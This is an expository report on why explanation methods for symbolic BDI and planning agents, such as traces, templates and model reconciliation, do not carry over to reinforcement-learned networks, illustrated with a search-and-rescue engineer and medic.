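# Explaining the behaviour of machine-learning agents to human teammates, and why the methods used for symbolic agents do not carry over

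## Human teammates, symbolic agents and learned agents

A human-agent team consists of one or more people and one or more artificial agents that must coordinate to finish a task. An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Researchers develop such teams for disaster response, defence, health care and transport. The members depend on one another, so a person on the team often wants to know what an agent is doing and why. How hard that is to answer depends on how the developers built the agent. Some agents store their goals and their beliefs about the world as readable statements, and a short program can assemble an answer from those. Other agents run on a neural network, a large collection of numbers that training has adjusted until the agent performs well. Nobody wrote goals or beliefs into those numbers, and turning them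 into an explanation a teammate can use is still an open research problem.

In older research on human teams, a team must have common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report by a US expert committee on military uses of AI, applies those criteria to machines. They exclude equipment such as a helmet or a map, however heavily a soldier relies on it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling AI a "teammate" because the word implies more than designers can deliver. He prefers terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it plain that the person is in charge. The committee granted that the AI systems of the time fell well short of an effective teammate, but kept the word as a standard to build towards. It also said that a machine teammate need not have the same authority as a human one. The dispute makes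 little difference to explanation, because people who work next to a machine need to know what it will do next whichever term is used.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated search-and-rescue task in which an engineer and a medic move through a grid of rooms. Neither sees the whole building. The engineer can remove rubble. The medic can treat victims, but rubble may hide them until the engineer clears it. Both are software in the original task, but suppose that a person plays the medic. The engineer walks east and leaves a plainly visible pile of rubble standing. The medic cannot clear it herself. Without knowing why the engineer left it, she has to choose between waiting beside it, following the engineer and searching somewhere else.

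### What a teammate has to know

People can plan their actions around a teammate's only if they can predict what the teammate will do. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from this observation about human teams and arrives at ten requirements for machines, including that an agent make its status and intentions obvious to its teammates. As a warning, the paper describes highly automated flight-management systems on commercial jets, which in some situations often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why it was doing that and what it would do next.

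Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned requirements of this sort into properties that a designer can build for:

- Observability means that a member makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge about the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to the others. The medic can find out that the engineer is exploring.
- Predictability means that others can reasonably rely on a member's actions when they plan their own. The medic can count on the engineer coming back for the rubble, or count on it staying away.
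- Directability means that members can influence one another's behaviour, by an order or by something as slight as a warning. The medic can call the engineer back.

All of this applies to both teammates, so a good engineer agent would also notice the medic's signals, anticipate her actions and warn her of trouble.

Johnson and colleagues point out that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and they use the dependencies between team members to decide what is relevant. The medic cannot treat a buried victim before the engineer has cleared the rubble. They call this a "hard" dependency, and it makes the engineer's plans for the rubble relevant to the medic. A "soft" dependency only offers a chance to work better together, as when a colleague mentions that he is running late. The medic's work does not depend in either way on how the engineer computes its route around a table,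 so that information is not relevant to her.

Reasons are worth sharing because one reason covers many actions. The medic learns about only one step from the message "moving east". If she learns that the engineer explores every room before it clears anything, she can work out most of its later steps. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues make this argument in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, and add that people trust an agent more when they have some insight into its reasoning, and therefore coordinate with it more readily. Experiments are needed to show whether teams then get better results. People who work with agents do seem to want to know what the agent will do later. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026; XAI is short for explainable AI), participants had a learned teammate that announced which subtask it had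 chosen. They wanted it to commit further ahead than the next subtask, and to respond to their own situation and mistakes.

Developers and auditors also want explanations, but of a different sort, and much of the research on explainable AI has been aimed at them. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, separates "data-driven" explanation, which traces a model's output back to the input data, from "goal-driven" explanation, in which an agent justifies its behaviour to a lay user. A ranking of the input numbers that contributed most to the move east may help a developer who suspects a fault, but it would not help the medic understand the move.

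An auditor works after the event, with a log and plenty of time. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) lists what an auditor needs to establish: why the system carried out a step at that point, what evidence it used and whether it kept to the formal constraints. The medic may well care about the first, but she has no use for a validation record and has perhaps a few seconds. The National Academies committee doubted that people can absorb extensive explanations under heavy workload. It expected real-time displays to support immediate decisions, and explanations mostly to improve the understanding of the agent that a person brings to the next mission. That seems right for long explanations, but less obviously so for a single sentence given as the engineer turns away from the rubble.

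### Symbolic agents and trained networks

A symbolic agent uses explicit rules or planning to choose its actions, based on human-readable statements about the world. A very simple example is an engineer program with the rule "if there is rubble in this room, remove it". More capable symbolic agents keep a model of their surroundings and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

The kind of symbolic agent that matters most for explanation is the BDI agent, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. The scheme comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people reason about what to do. Beliefs are the agent's stored statements about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has adopted. For an agent exploring a set of rooms, "the east room is unexplored" would be a belief, "explore every room" a desire and "go to the east room" an intention.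 These terms refer to entries in a data structure, and the rest of this report does not assume that a program has a mind.

A sub-symbolic component is a part of an agent, usually a neural network, whose knowledge is stored as learned numbers. An example is a module that takes a camera image and returns the label "rubble". An agent can combine symbolic and sub-symbolic components, for instance by feeding the output of this camera module to a rule-based planner. In other agents, a neural network handles every step from raw observation to choice of action.

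Whatever is inside, an agent has a policy: the function, learned or programmed, that gives its action for each situation. Zhang and colleagues write it π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If π(east | s) = 0.9, an engineer in state s goes east nine times out of ten. Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. A designer might give the engineer +10 whenever the team saves a victim and −0.1 for every step. Training then adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

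r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?", and the "that" is called the foil. Even if the medic only asks "why?", she wants to know why the engineer went east instead of clearing the rubble. "I went east rather than clear the rubble because I explore first" would answer her. People generally prefer simple, contrastive explanations to exhaustive traces, a finding from cognitive science that *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) treats as well established.

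Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what actually produced the behaviour. If the engineer went east because of a rule about unexplored rooms, "I went east to look for a fire extinguisher" would be unfaithful, however sensible it sounded. A record of the rules that a symbolic agent applied is faithful by construction, as *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* observes, because it consists of the steps that led to the action. Faithfulness matters to a team because the medic will base her plans on the explanation she hears. A plausible but false one could send her to the wrong room, whereas with no explanation she would at least have stayed cautious.

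### The problem as stated in 2018

In a 2018 paper on explanation in human-agent teams, Mark Neerincx, Jasper van der Waa, Frank Kaptein and Jurriaan van Diggelen wrote that symbolic AI, and BDI agents in particular, gives developers explicit opportunities to generate explanations that human team members can understand and use. Others had already built explanation methods for agents in simulated firefighting and tactical air combat. But Neerincx and his colleagues expected agents to contain more and more sub-symbolic machine learning, and for such methods it was "far from clear how to derive an explanation logic", meaning a procedure that turns what is inside an agent, or what it does, into an explanation for a person. Their proposed framework, which handles perception and decision separately, solves part of the problem.

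The advantage they saw in BDI agents, beyond readability, was that these agents store their reasons as beliefs and goals, which people also use to explain each other's behaviour. Sado and colleagues give the example of a boy who opened the window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. Turning a BDI agent's records into an explanation that the listener finds natural therefore takes very little translation.

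Learned agents lack this material and also increase the need for it. Klein and colleagues noted in 2004 that making agents more adaptable might make them less predictable. The National Academies committee added that people will struggle to keep an accurate picture of a system that keeps learning and changing while they work with it.

Since 2018, large language models have become able to produce a fluent explanation of almost any action on request. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from the autonomous agents research community, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn against treating this as a solution. A fluent rationale may make people readier to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't identify what the recommendation was based on, and the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out can omit factors that influenced the answer. Mirsky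 and colleagues still turn to BDI architectures when they want an explicit record of what an agent believes and intends. Ensuring that an explanation reflects the actual cause of the behaviour remains about as hard as the 2018 paper suggested.

### Two engineers, one move

Take first an engineer built as a BDI agent. At the moment when it leaves the rubble behind, its memory might contain the following:

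- Goal: explore every room.
- Belief: the east room is unexplored.
- Belief: there is rubble in this room.
- Rule: while any room is unexplored, go to the nearest one; remove rubble only when none is left.

Harbers and colleagues programmed an agent with rules much like this one for a game in which a person and an agent fetch coloured blocks. The agent sent its human partner messages such as "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block". The engineer can produce its answer in the same way, by copying out the goal and the belief that made the rule apply: "I am going east because I want to explore every room before I clear rubble, and the east room is still unexplored." From this the medic learns why the engineer is not clearing the rubble, which was her foil, and that it will come back for the pile, though not soon. She can search another part of the building in the meantime, or order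 the engineer to turn round.

Now replace the BDI program with a trained network. It receives the state as a list of numbers (the engineer's position, which rooms it has visited, where it has seen rubble) and returns a probability for each available action. Invented but typical values would be:

| Action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Go east | 0.90 |
| Go north | 0.04 |
| Remove rubble | 0.03 |
| Go south | 0.02 |
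| Go west | 0.01 |

The engineer goes east. From this table, a program could tell the medic, "I went east because going east had the highest probability." That explanation is faithful, but she learns nothing from it that she had not already seen. The 0.03 beside "remove rubble" shows that the foil was much less probable than going east, but not why.

One might suspect that a cleverer program could squeeze a reason out of the table. It could not, and the search-and-rescue task shows why. Zhang and colleagues describe two behaviours for the engineer: "Search", which puts visiting unexplored rooms first, and "Rescue", which puts removing rubble first. In one of their examples a step east fits both, and only the follow-up move reveals which behaviour the engineer is following. In the medic's case a Rescue engineer might be on its way to a second pile further east. Imagine, then, one network trained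 to follow Search and another trained to follow Rescue, and suppose that in the present state s both return exactly the table above:

π_Search(a|s) = π_Rescue(a|s) for every action a.

A program that reads only the table must give the medic the same answer in both cases because its input is the same. But one engineer is exploring and the other is heading for rubble, so the correct answers differ. The medic should also respond differently to each. With a Rescue engineer, the medic should follow closely and be ready to treat whoever is under the second pile.

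Knowing the reward would not fix the explanation either. Designers could train both networks with the same reward of +10 for each saved victim and −0.1 for each step, and "because it tends to save victims" would fit moving east, moving north and removing the rubble equally well. The two engineers differ in their networks' learned parameters and in what each would do one room further on, but the table for state s includes neither.

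## How a symbolic agent explains its actions

The BDI engineer could tell the medic why it was going east because its goal and beliefs were entries in its memory when it turned. A BDI program creates and updates such entries in a cycle that repeats for as long as it runs. In the version that Harbers and colleagues describe, the agent first perceives its surroundings and updates its beliefs and goals. It then looks for plans that fit them, adds those plans to its intentions, and picks one intention to pursue. If that intention is a single action, the agent performs it, and if it is a subgoal, the agent looks for a plan to reach it.

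Each step changes something in memory, so a logging program can write down every change as it happens. The list of these changes, in order of time, is the agent's trace. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, built a logger of this kind for Jason, a language for programming BDI agents. With their types of log entry, the engineer's trace around the moment when it leaves the rubble might look like this:

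| Step of the cycle | Entries in the trace |
|---|---|
| Perceive | New percept: rubble in this room |
| Update beliefs | Belief added: there is rubble in this room |
| Select a plan | Plan selected for the goal "explore every room": go to the nearest unexplored room |
| Act | Intention created: go to the east room. Action triggered: move east. Action finished: move east |

A program explains the move east by reading the trace from the bottom up. It finds the intention the action belonged to, then the plan and goal behind that intention, and then the beliefs that made the plan applicable. It then only has to put what it found into words.

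### From a rule to a sentence

Harbers and colleagues wrote their block-fetching agent in a BDI language named GOAL, and they print two of its rules. One of them decides when the agent delivers a block. It has these parts:

| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a-goal(deliverSequence)` | Condition: the agent has the goal of delivering the whole sequence of blocks |
| `available(Me)` | Condition: the agent believes that it is free |
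| `toPickUp(Block,Color)` | Condition: it believes that a block of this colour is there to pick up |
| `in(Block,Room)` | Condition: it believes that the block is in this room |
| `adopt(delivered(Block))` | Result: the agent adopts the goal of delivering this block |
| `insert(delivering(Me,Block))` | Result: it adds the belief that it is delivering this block |

The capitalized words are blanks that GOAL fills in from the agent's memory. Suppose the agent is free and its memory records a light green block in Room C2 that is ready to pick up. All the conditions then hold with Color = light green and Room = C2, so the rule fires. The agent adopts the goal of delivering that block and sets off for Room C2.

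A sentence template then joins the action, "I am going to Room C2", to the new goal, "to deliver a light green block". The result is one of the sample messages that Harbers and colleagues list for their team experiment, which a later section covers. They list the messages separately from the rules, so matching this message to the rule is a reconstruction, but the rule had to look up both the room and the colour before it could fire.

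The other printed rule sends the agent to search a room. It applies only if the agent knows of no block that it can pick up, and if nobody has checked the next room or is checking it now. A program can also use the rules to answer a contrastive question. If the human partner asks why the agent is searching and not delivering, the program can test the conditions of the delivery rule one by one. The condition `toPickUp(Block,Color)` fails, which gives the answer "because I don't know of any block that I can deliver". The agent in the experiment never gave answers like this and only named the goal of an action.

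### Choosing what to leave out

The message about Room C2 leaves out most of what led to the action. The agent acted on two goals and three beliefs, and each belief had its own source. For example, the agent may have seen the block or been told about it by its partner. If each of the three beliefs had come from another rule with three beliefs in its condition, a complete explanation going back two steps would include twelve beliefs. A teammate has no use for that much detail, so the agent needs a way to choose which goals and beliefs to mention.

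Harbers and colleagues always explained an action by giving the agent's goal, partly because a program can read the goal directly from a BDI agent's memory. They later wondered whether information about the agent's strategy would have been more useful. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, count a 2010 user evaluation by Joost Broekens and colleagues among other work that limited an explanation to a single element, such as one belief or one goal.

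Winikoff and Sidorenko ran a survey to find out which elements people want. Participants imagined a phone assistant, SAM, that knows they get home by walking, cycling or taking the bus. One day SAM buys them a bus ticket without asking, and since they usually walk or cycle, they press a "please explain" button. The possible answers combined four elements:

- Beliefs: no bicycle was available, and money was.
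- A desire: SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus.
- A link, which connects one step to the step it makes possible: SAM had to buy the ticket so that the user could take the bus.
- A valuing, which expresses what the agent prefers and why: the bus is the quickest way home, and SAM believes that speed matters most to this user.

Each participant saw five explanations in random order, rated them on seven-point scales for being believable, acceptable and comprehensible, and then ranked them from most to least preferred. The ranking came out in three tiers:

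| What the explanation contained | Tier |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | First |
| All four elements | Second |
| Valuing only | Second |
| Beliefs only | Third |
| Beliefs and desire | Third |

In Winikoff and Sidorenko's statistical model of these rankings, including a valuing in an explanation multiplied the odds that people preferred it by about eleven. Including beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7. The difference between those two was not statistically significant, so the survey did not show clearly whether people prefer explanations that give goals or beliefs. Including a link cut the odds by 69 per cent, but only the longest explanation contained one, and Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge that people may have disliked its length.

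The researchers conclude that one element is too little, since the favourite explanation had two kinds of element. But the valuing on its own also beat the combination of beliefs and desire, so what an explanation contains seems to matter more than how many elements it has. The survey also used only one scenario, and the researchers recruited participants through business-school lectures, emails to students and social media. None of the participants had to coordinate with SAM, and the explanation people like best may not be the one that best helps them predict an agent.

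If the result does hold for teams, it counts against the claim that BDI agents come with their explanations ready-made. An ordinary BDI program has no valuings, and the mechanism that Winikoff and Sidorenko evaluated needs programmers to add them. The engineer's rule puts exploring ahead of clearing rubble, but nothing in its memory records why. Its designer may have reasoned that an unexplored room might hold someone who can't wait, but the engineer cannot give the medic that reason unless the designer also wrote it into the program.

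### Letting the listener ask

Another way to handle selecting reasons is to start with one and let the listener ask for more. Winikoff and Sidorenko suggest testing interactive explanations like this. In a strict form of the idea for BDI agents, the person and the agent compare their accounts of what happened until they find where the accounts differ.

The engineer agent's version is its trace. The medic's version is made up of the rules she thinks the engineer has, the priority she thinks they have, and what she thinks it has seen. She begins by asking why the engineer took an action, or why it did not take another. If she asks why it took an action, the engineer names the plan behind it. She can accept this, or object that she knows of no such plan or that a different plan should have come first. She can also ask why the plan applied. The engineer then lists the beliefs in the plan's condition,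 and she can challenge any of them. If a belief came from perception, the questioning stops there. If an earlier plan produced it, she can ask about that plan.

Suppose she asks why the engineer didn't clear the rubble. The engineer asks which plan she expected it to follow, and she names the rule about removing rubble. The engineer answers that exploring comes first while any room is unexplored. She accepts that, but challenges the belief that the east room is unexplored, because she searched it herself a few minutes ago. The engineer's trace contains no report of her search. They agree on the rules and differ only on one fact, probably because a message got lost, and she can correct the engineer in a few words. The ready-made sentence about exploring the east room would have told her what the engineer believed, but she would have had to work out for herself where the mistake was.

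Such a dialogue always ends, because each answer either settles a point or leads to an earlier moment, and the run had a first moment. If both sides apply the rules correctly but still disagree about an action, there must be a difference for them to find in their rules, priorities, starting beliefs or perceptions. But a tired medic may misapply the rules, and she may not have time for six or seven exchanges. Yan and colleagues discuss dialogue methods among aids for debugging, and long dialogues seem better suited to that use because time is less of a problem.

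### One log at several levels

Yan and colleagues leave less to the listener. They produce several accounts of the same run in advance, each for a different readership. Their example is a toy robot from a textbook on Jason, which fetches beer for its owner but must respect a health rule of ten beers a day. The owner asks for one too many and the robot refuses. They describe the refusal in three ways:

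- The implementation level is for programmers. Its account has twelve entries, including the number of the reasoning cycle, the code of the available plan and the completion of each internal operation.
- The design level is for software architects, and uses BDI terms only. The robot adopted the goal `has(owner,beer)`, found no applicable plan, switched to a plan named `too_much_beer` for handling the failure, and informed the owner.
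- The domain level is for users. The robot received a request, found that the daily limit ruled it out, and refused.

The program builds the higher accounts from the lower ones by pattern matching. For example, when "plan selected" and "intention created" both occur at the implementation level, it writes a single "new intention" at the design level. Within a level, a second set of rules links each event to the events that explain it. At the design level, these rules link an action to an intention, and the intention to a goal.

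To test the tool, Yan and colleagues planted bugs in the robot. In one test they deleted the step in which it opens the fridge. The log showed that the robot had failed to take the beer and had therefore given up its goal, but not that the fridge was shut. In another test they deleted the line that updates the robot's beliefs after a delivery, so the robot kept ordering beer that it already had. Here the log was much more helpful. It showed that the robot had chosen a plan whose condition was that there was no beer in the fridge, which revealed the false belief behind orders that looked senseless from the outside.

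Teammates need domain-level explanations, but Yan and colleagues have only sketched that level, and their prototype covers the other two. To build it, experts would have to define its events and causes separately for every application. The design level is a poor substitute because its explanation of why the robot refused the owner's request cites the intention to handle a failure of the goal `has(owner,beer)` but omits the daily limit, which is what the owner wanted to know. The tool also can't explain why an agent did *not* do something, and Yan and colleagues have not yet tested it with users.

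### Explaining by correcting the listener's model

Unlike the methods so far, which start from what went on inside the agent, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) starts from what the listener has wrong. It covers planning agents that look for the lowest-cost way to reach a goal in their model of the task. The model includes the current state of the world and each action's requirements and cost. A person watching the agent also has a model of the task. If the agent's plan is not the best one in her model, it will puzzle her. The agent can explain the plan by telling her where the two models differ, which is called model reconciliation.

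Let π be the agent's plan, which is optimal in the agent's own model. Let M be the person's model, and M′ the same model after the agent has corrected some of the facts in it. In the formulation of Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, an explanation is complete if

cost(π, M′) = cost\*(M′)

The left side is the cost of the agent's plan in the corrected model. The right side is the cost of the lowest-cost plan in that model for the same start and goal. When the two are equal, the person can no longer think of a better plan. A *minimal* complete explanation achieves this with the fewest corrections.

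Suppose the engineer now has to reach the far end of the building. There are three routes. When clear, the north route takes 4 minutes, the middle route 6 and the south route 9. The medic's map dates from before the disaster and is wrong in five places. Rubble has closed the north and middle routes, and a door on the south route that her map shows as locked is open. A storeroom has collapsed and the basement has flooded, but neither is on any of the routes. The engineer takes the south route, and the medic wonders why.

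| What the engineer has told her so far | Cheapest route on her map | South route on her map |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | North, 4 minutes | Impossible |
| The south door is open | North, 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Also: rubble has closed the north route | Middle, 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Also: rubble has closed the middle route | South, 9 minutes | 9 minutes |

The two costs are equal only in the last row, so the minimal complete explanation has three corrections and leaves out the storeroom and the basement. If the engineer had corrected only the facts that its own route depends on, it would have stopped after the correction about the open door. The medic would then have known that the plan could work, but not why the engineer preferred it to a route that seemed less than half as long.

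Chakraborti and colleagues tested the idea in two studies with maps of this kind. In the first, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans each. For each plan, they saw the true map and a teammate's faulty map, which they had to annotate until the plan made sense. The researchers asked 12 participants only to show that the plan was correct and optimal, and these participants mostly listed every difference between the maps. Another 10 were also asked to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimal complete ones. People can evidently produce such explanations, but they did so mainly when asked to be brief.

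Some participants went beyond the formula by comparing the plan with particular alternatives the teammate might have had in mind, or by comparing the costs. Chakraborti and colleagues also noticed that an explanation can be shorter once the plan is over. If the medic has watched the engineer walk through the south door, she does not need to hear that it was open.

In the second study, 27 participants played a commander outside the building. On each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and judged whether it was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one, and each request for an explanation deducted 5. Those who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly, and most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. The result is encouraging, but Chakraborti and colleagues report accuracy only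 for people who had requested an explanation, so it is hard to say how much the explanations improved their judgements. The participants also judged the plans on a screen, with no task of their own to do at the same time.

An agent can avoid some explanations by doing what the person expects. The engineer could clear the north route just because the medic thinks of it as the obvious way, even though clearing it would take longer than walking round. Chakraborti and colleagues included plans like this in the second study, along with compromises:

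| Type of plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the person expects | None | 16 |

Going without explanations nearly tripled the cost, and participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed these requests to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of checking a plan by eye.

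A later minimal explanation can also undo an earlier one. Suppose the engineer explains another plan by mentioning a gap in a wall. If the medic's map still lacks the pile of rubble behind the gap, the gap looks like a short cut, and the earlier trip along the south route seems foolish again. Zakershahrak and colleagues met a related problem when they split explanations into parts and delivered each part during the task, before the action it concerned. A later part can cast doubt on an action the person had already accepted. One of their methods chooses the parts to prevent this. Another explains only the next action, assuming that a busy person won't reconsider earlier ones. In a simulated rover task, participants found the split explanations less mentally demanding than the baselines and preferred them.

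All of this requires the agent to know the medic's map. In the studies by Chakraborti and colleagues, the researchers supplied both maps. On a real team, the agent would have to infer the medic's map from what she says and does.

### What these methods take as given

Each of these methods uses some or all of five inputs, which a symbolic agent has because its programmers put them there and which a trained network does not automatically provide:

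- **Stored beliefs.** A program can look up the agent's beliefs one at a time. The message about the light green block needed the entry for the block's room. Model reconciliation needs a whole task model in this form, so that the agent can correct one fact and leave the others alone.
- **An explicit goal.** The memory contains the result that the agent is working towards, apart from the actions that lead there. The words "to deliver a light green block" come from such an entry. A planner also needs the goal before it can work out the cheapest plan in the medic's model.
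- **A plan that persists.** The agent adopts a plan and normally keeps to it until the plan succeeds or fails. If it chose afresh at every step, the reason it gave for going to Room C2 might no longer apply by the time its partner had read the message.
- **Shared words.** Programmers named the entries in terms that the teammate also uses. A template can easily turn `has(owner,beer)` into English. In one of the logs that Yan and colleagues print, the plan for refusing a beer has the name `p__3`, which would mean nothing to the owner.
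- **A trace that is itself the cause of the action.** This is what makes an explanation drawn from the trace faithful. If someone deleted the belief that the block is in Room C2, the delivery rule would not fire for that block and the agent would do something else. In model reconciliation, the corresponding requirement is that the agent really does choose its plans by minimising cost in the model that it describes to the person.

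## Why the symbolic method does not carry over to trained networks

If the developers replace the engineer's BDI program with a trained network but keep the program that writes its explanations, that program will still need a goal, a plan and some beliefs, but the network contains only arrays of numbers. In *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues call such models black boxes because they contain no explicit representation of knowledge. But a network that reliably gets victims out must somehow respond to rubble, doors and unexplored rooms. For each of the five inputs, it may have something that does part of the same job, and an explaining program might be able to use it.

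### Beliefs spread over many units

A BDI program stores "there is rubble in this room" as one entry. A network computes its output through layers of units, each of which holds a number that depends on the numbers before it. A single fact usually affects many units, and a single unit usually responds to several facts. Two invented units are enough to show the difficulty:

| What is in the room | Unit A | Unit B |
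|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rubble | 1 | 1 |
| A victim | 1 | −1 |
| Rubble and a victim | 2 | 0 |

A 1 in unit A can indicate either rubble or a victim, so a program can't use that value alone to distinguish them. But half the sum of the two units is 1 if there is rubble and 0 if there is none, so anyone who knows this formula can work out whether rubble is present.

Researchers look for such formulas by probing. They train a simple function that takes the network's activations, which are the values of its units, and predicts something a person can understand. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the function has to be simple to avoid trivial results. A powerful function might compute the prediced property without relying on the network to have done so.

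A probe can detect a fact that the network does not use. The engineer's network may register rubble even if its choice of direction depends only on the position of the doors. To test whether the network uses a fact, researchers edit the activations and check whether the behaviour changes. The edit should change only the intended fact, a condition that *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) calls selectivity. In the last row of the table, subtracting 1 from both units removes the rubble and keeps the victim, while setting unit A to zero removes both.

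Some networks pass both tests. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses one that predicts moves in a board game from a transcript of the moves so far. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations, but similar probes fail on an untrained network. When researchers edit this internal board state, the predicted moves shift towards those that would be legal on the edited board. So a network can have something that works like a belief, but it has no list of beliefs that a program can search. Before a program can look up whether the engineer registers rubble, someone has to think to ask about rubble, collect labelled examples and train a probe.

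### One behaviour, many possible goals

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but the training program uses it only to adjust the network. The finished policy would run just as well if the developers deleted the reward, so the reward is not a reliable guide to the engineer's goal. People also cannot infer the reward with certainty from the engineer's behaviour, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

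Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of such rewards. They were studying shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Let R be the original reward for moving from state s to state s′, and let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Then the shaped reward

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

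has the same optimal policy as R. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the engineer can free a victim under the rubble in the current room, for a reward of 8, or go east and free another victim on the next step, for a reward of 10. Either rescue ends the exercise. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 5 for the current room, 20 for the east room and 0 for the end of the exercise.

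| Move | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the east room | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 |
| Free the victim there | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Free the victim here instead | 8 | 8 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 3 |

With R, going east is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and staying is worth 8. With R′, going east is worth 13 + 0.9 × (−10) = 4 and staying is worth 3. Going east is better by 1 in both cases. R′ lowers both totals by 5, the potential of the starting room. It lowers the total for every route by this amount because the formula adds the potential of each later state on arrival and subtracts it again on departure, leaving only the starting potential.

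An engineer trained to act optimally under either reward would go east, but the apparent reason differs. Under R, it appears to go east to free the victim. R′ gives 13 points for entering the room and subtracts 10 for the rescue, so it looks as if the room were the goal.

Even someone who knew the exact probabilities in the policy could not tell whether the reward was R or R′. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider an agent that favours better actions without always choosing the best one. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a larger β means a stronger preference for the better action. With β = 2.2, the engineer goes east with probability 0.90 under both R and R′, because the probability depends only on the gap between the two actions' values, which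 is 1 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that it is never possible to tell from this kind of policy whether someone has shaped the reward in this way.

Watching all of training may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but has the same potentials added to its initial estimates of future reward. The two make the same updates throughout, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

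If the engineer always takes the best action, its behaviour reveals even less about its rewards. Going east is still best if the reward for freeing the victim here changes from 8 to −1,000. But the change alters the reason the engineer did not clear the rubble, which is what the medic asked about. With a reward of 8, the reason is that the other victim counted for slightly more, whereas with −1,000 it is that training heavily penalised clearing this pile.

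Some of this ambiguity does not matter to the medic. Shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, so R and R′ would lead her to expect the same moves. But she does need to know whether the reward is 8 or −1,000. If the east door jams and the engineer has to learn what to do instead, it would return to the rubble with a reward of 8 and stay away with a reward of −1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards that depend on where an action leads can be indistinguishable in one environment and differ by any amount in another, wherever the outcomes of actions have changed. Those outcomes often change in a collapsing building.

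### Choosing afresh at every step

The BDI engineer keeps walking east because "go to the east room" stays in its memory. The simplest kind of trained policy has no memory and chooses again at every step. It may still walk all the way to the east room, if it happens to choose east in every state along the way. But the message "I am going to the east room" would then be a forecast, because the policy stores no commitment to going there.

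Such forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look. If the engineer draws its actions at random from the table, and "east" has a probability of 0.9 at each step, the chance that it takes five steps east in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Developers can make it always take the most probable action, but a new sight or sound may still change which action that is.

When a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent abandons a plan, the change appears in its trace, and a program can tell the human teammate about it. A policy without memory has no plan to abandon, so no log entry shows that an earlier message to the teammate no longer holds. Agents trained to announce subtasks have the same problem. A recurrent network could keep a plan in some of the internal values it carries from one step to the next.

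### Words for what the network responds to

Even if researchers found the exact combination of units that sent the engineer east, they might have no word for what it responds to, which could be some mixture of light, door width and distance walked. Conversely, the medic may think of some rooms as "unsafe" when nothing in the network corresponds to that concept. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem vocabulary mismatch.

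Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character has to get past a skull to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over the skull, and a user asks why it doesn't walk left instead. The agent can simulate walking left in its internal model of the game and find that it fails. But the model may not contain a fact such as "the skull is on the left" that the agent could give as the reason. The agent could show the user the failed attempt, but the user might still not see what went wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues instead have the agent translate its reasoning into the user's terms, starting from a list of the user's own concepts.

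Ciatto and colleagues write I_A(X) for how easily a listener A can make sense of an object X. Explaining X means producing another object X′ such that I_A(X′) > I_A(X). The subscript is needed because the same X′ can help one listener and not another. "Unit 212 responds to narrow doorways" may help a developer, but the medic would still not know what the engineer is going to do.

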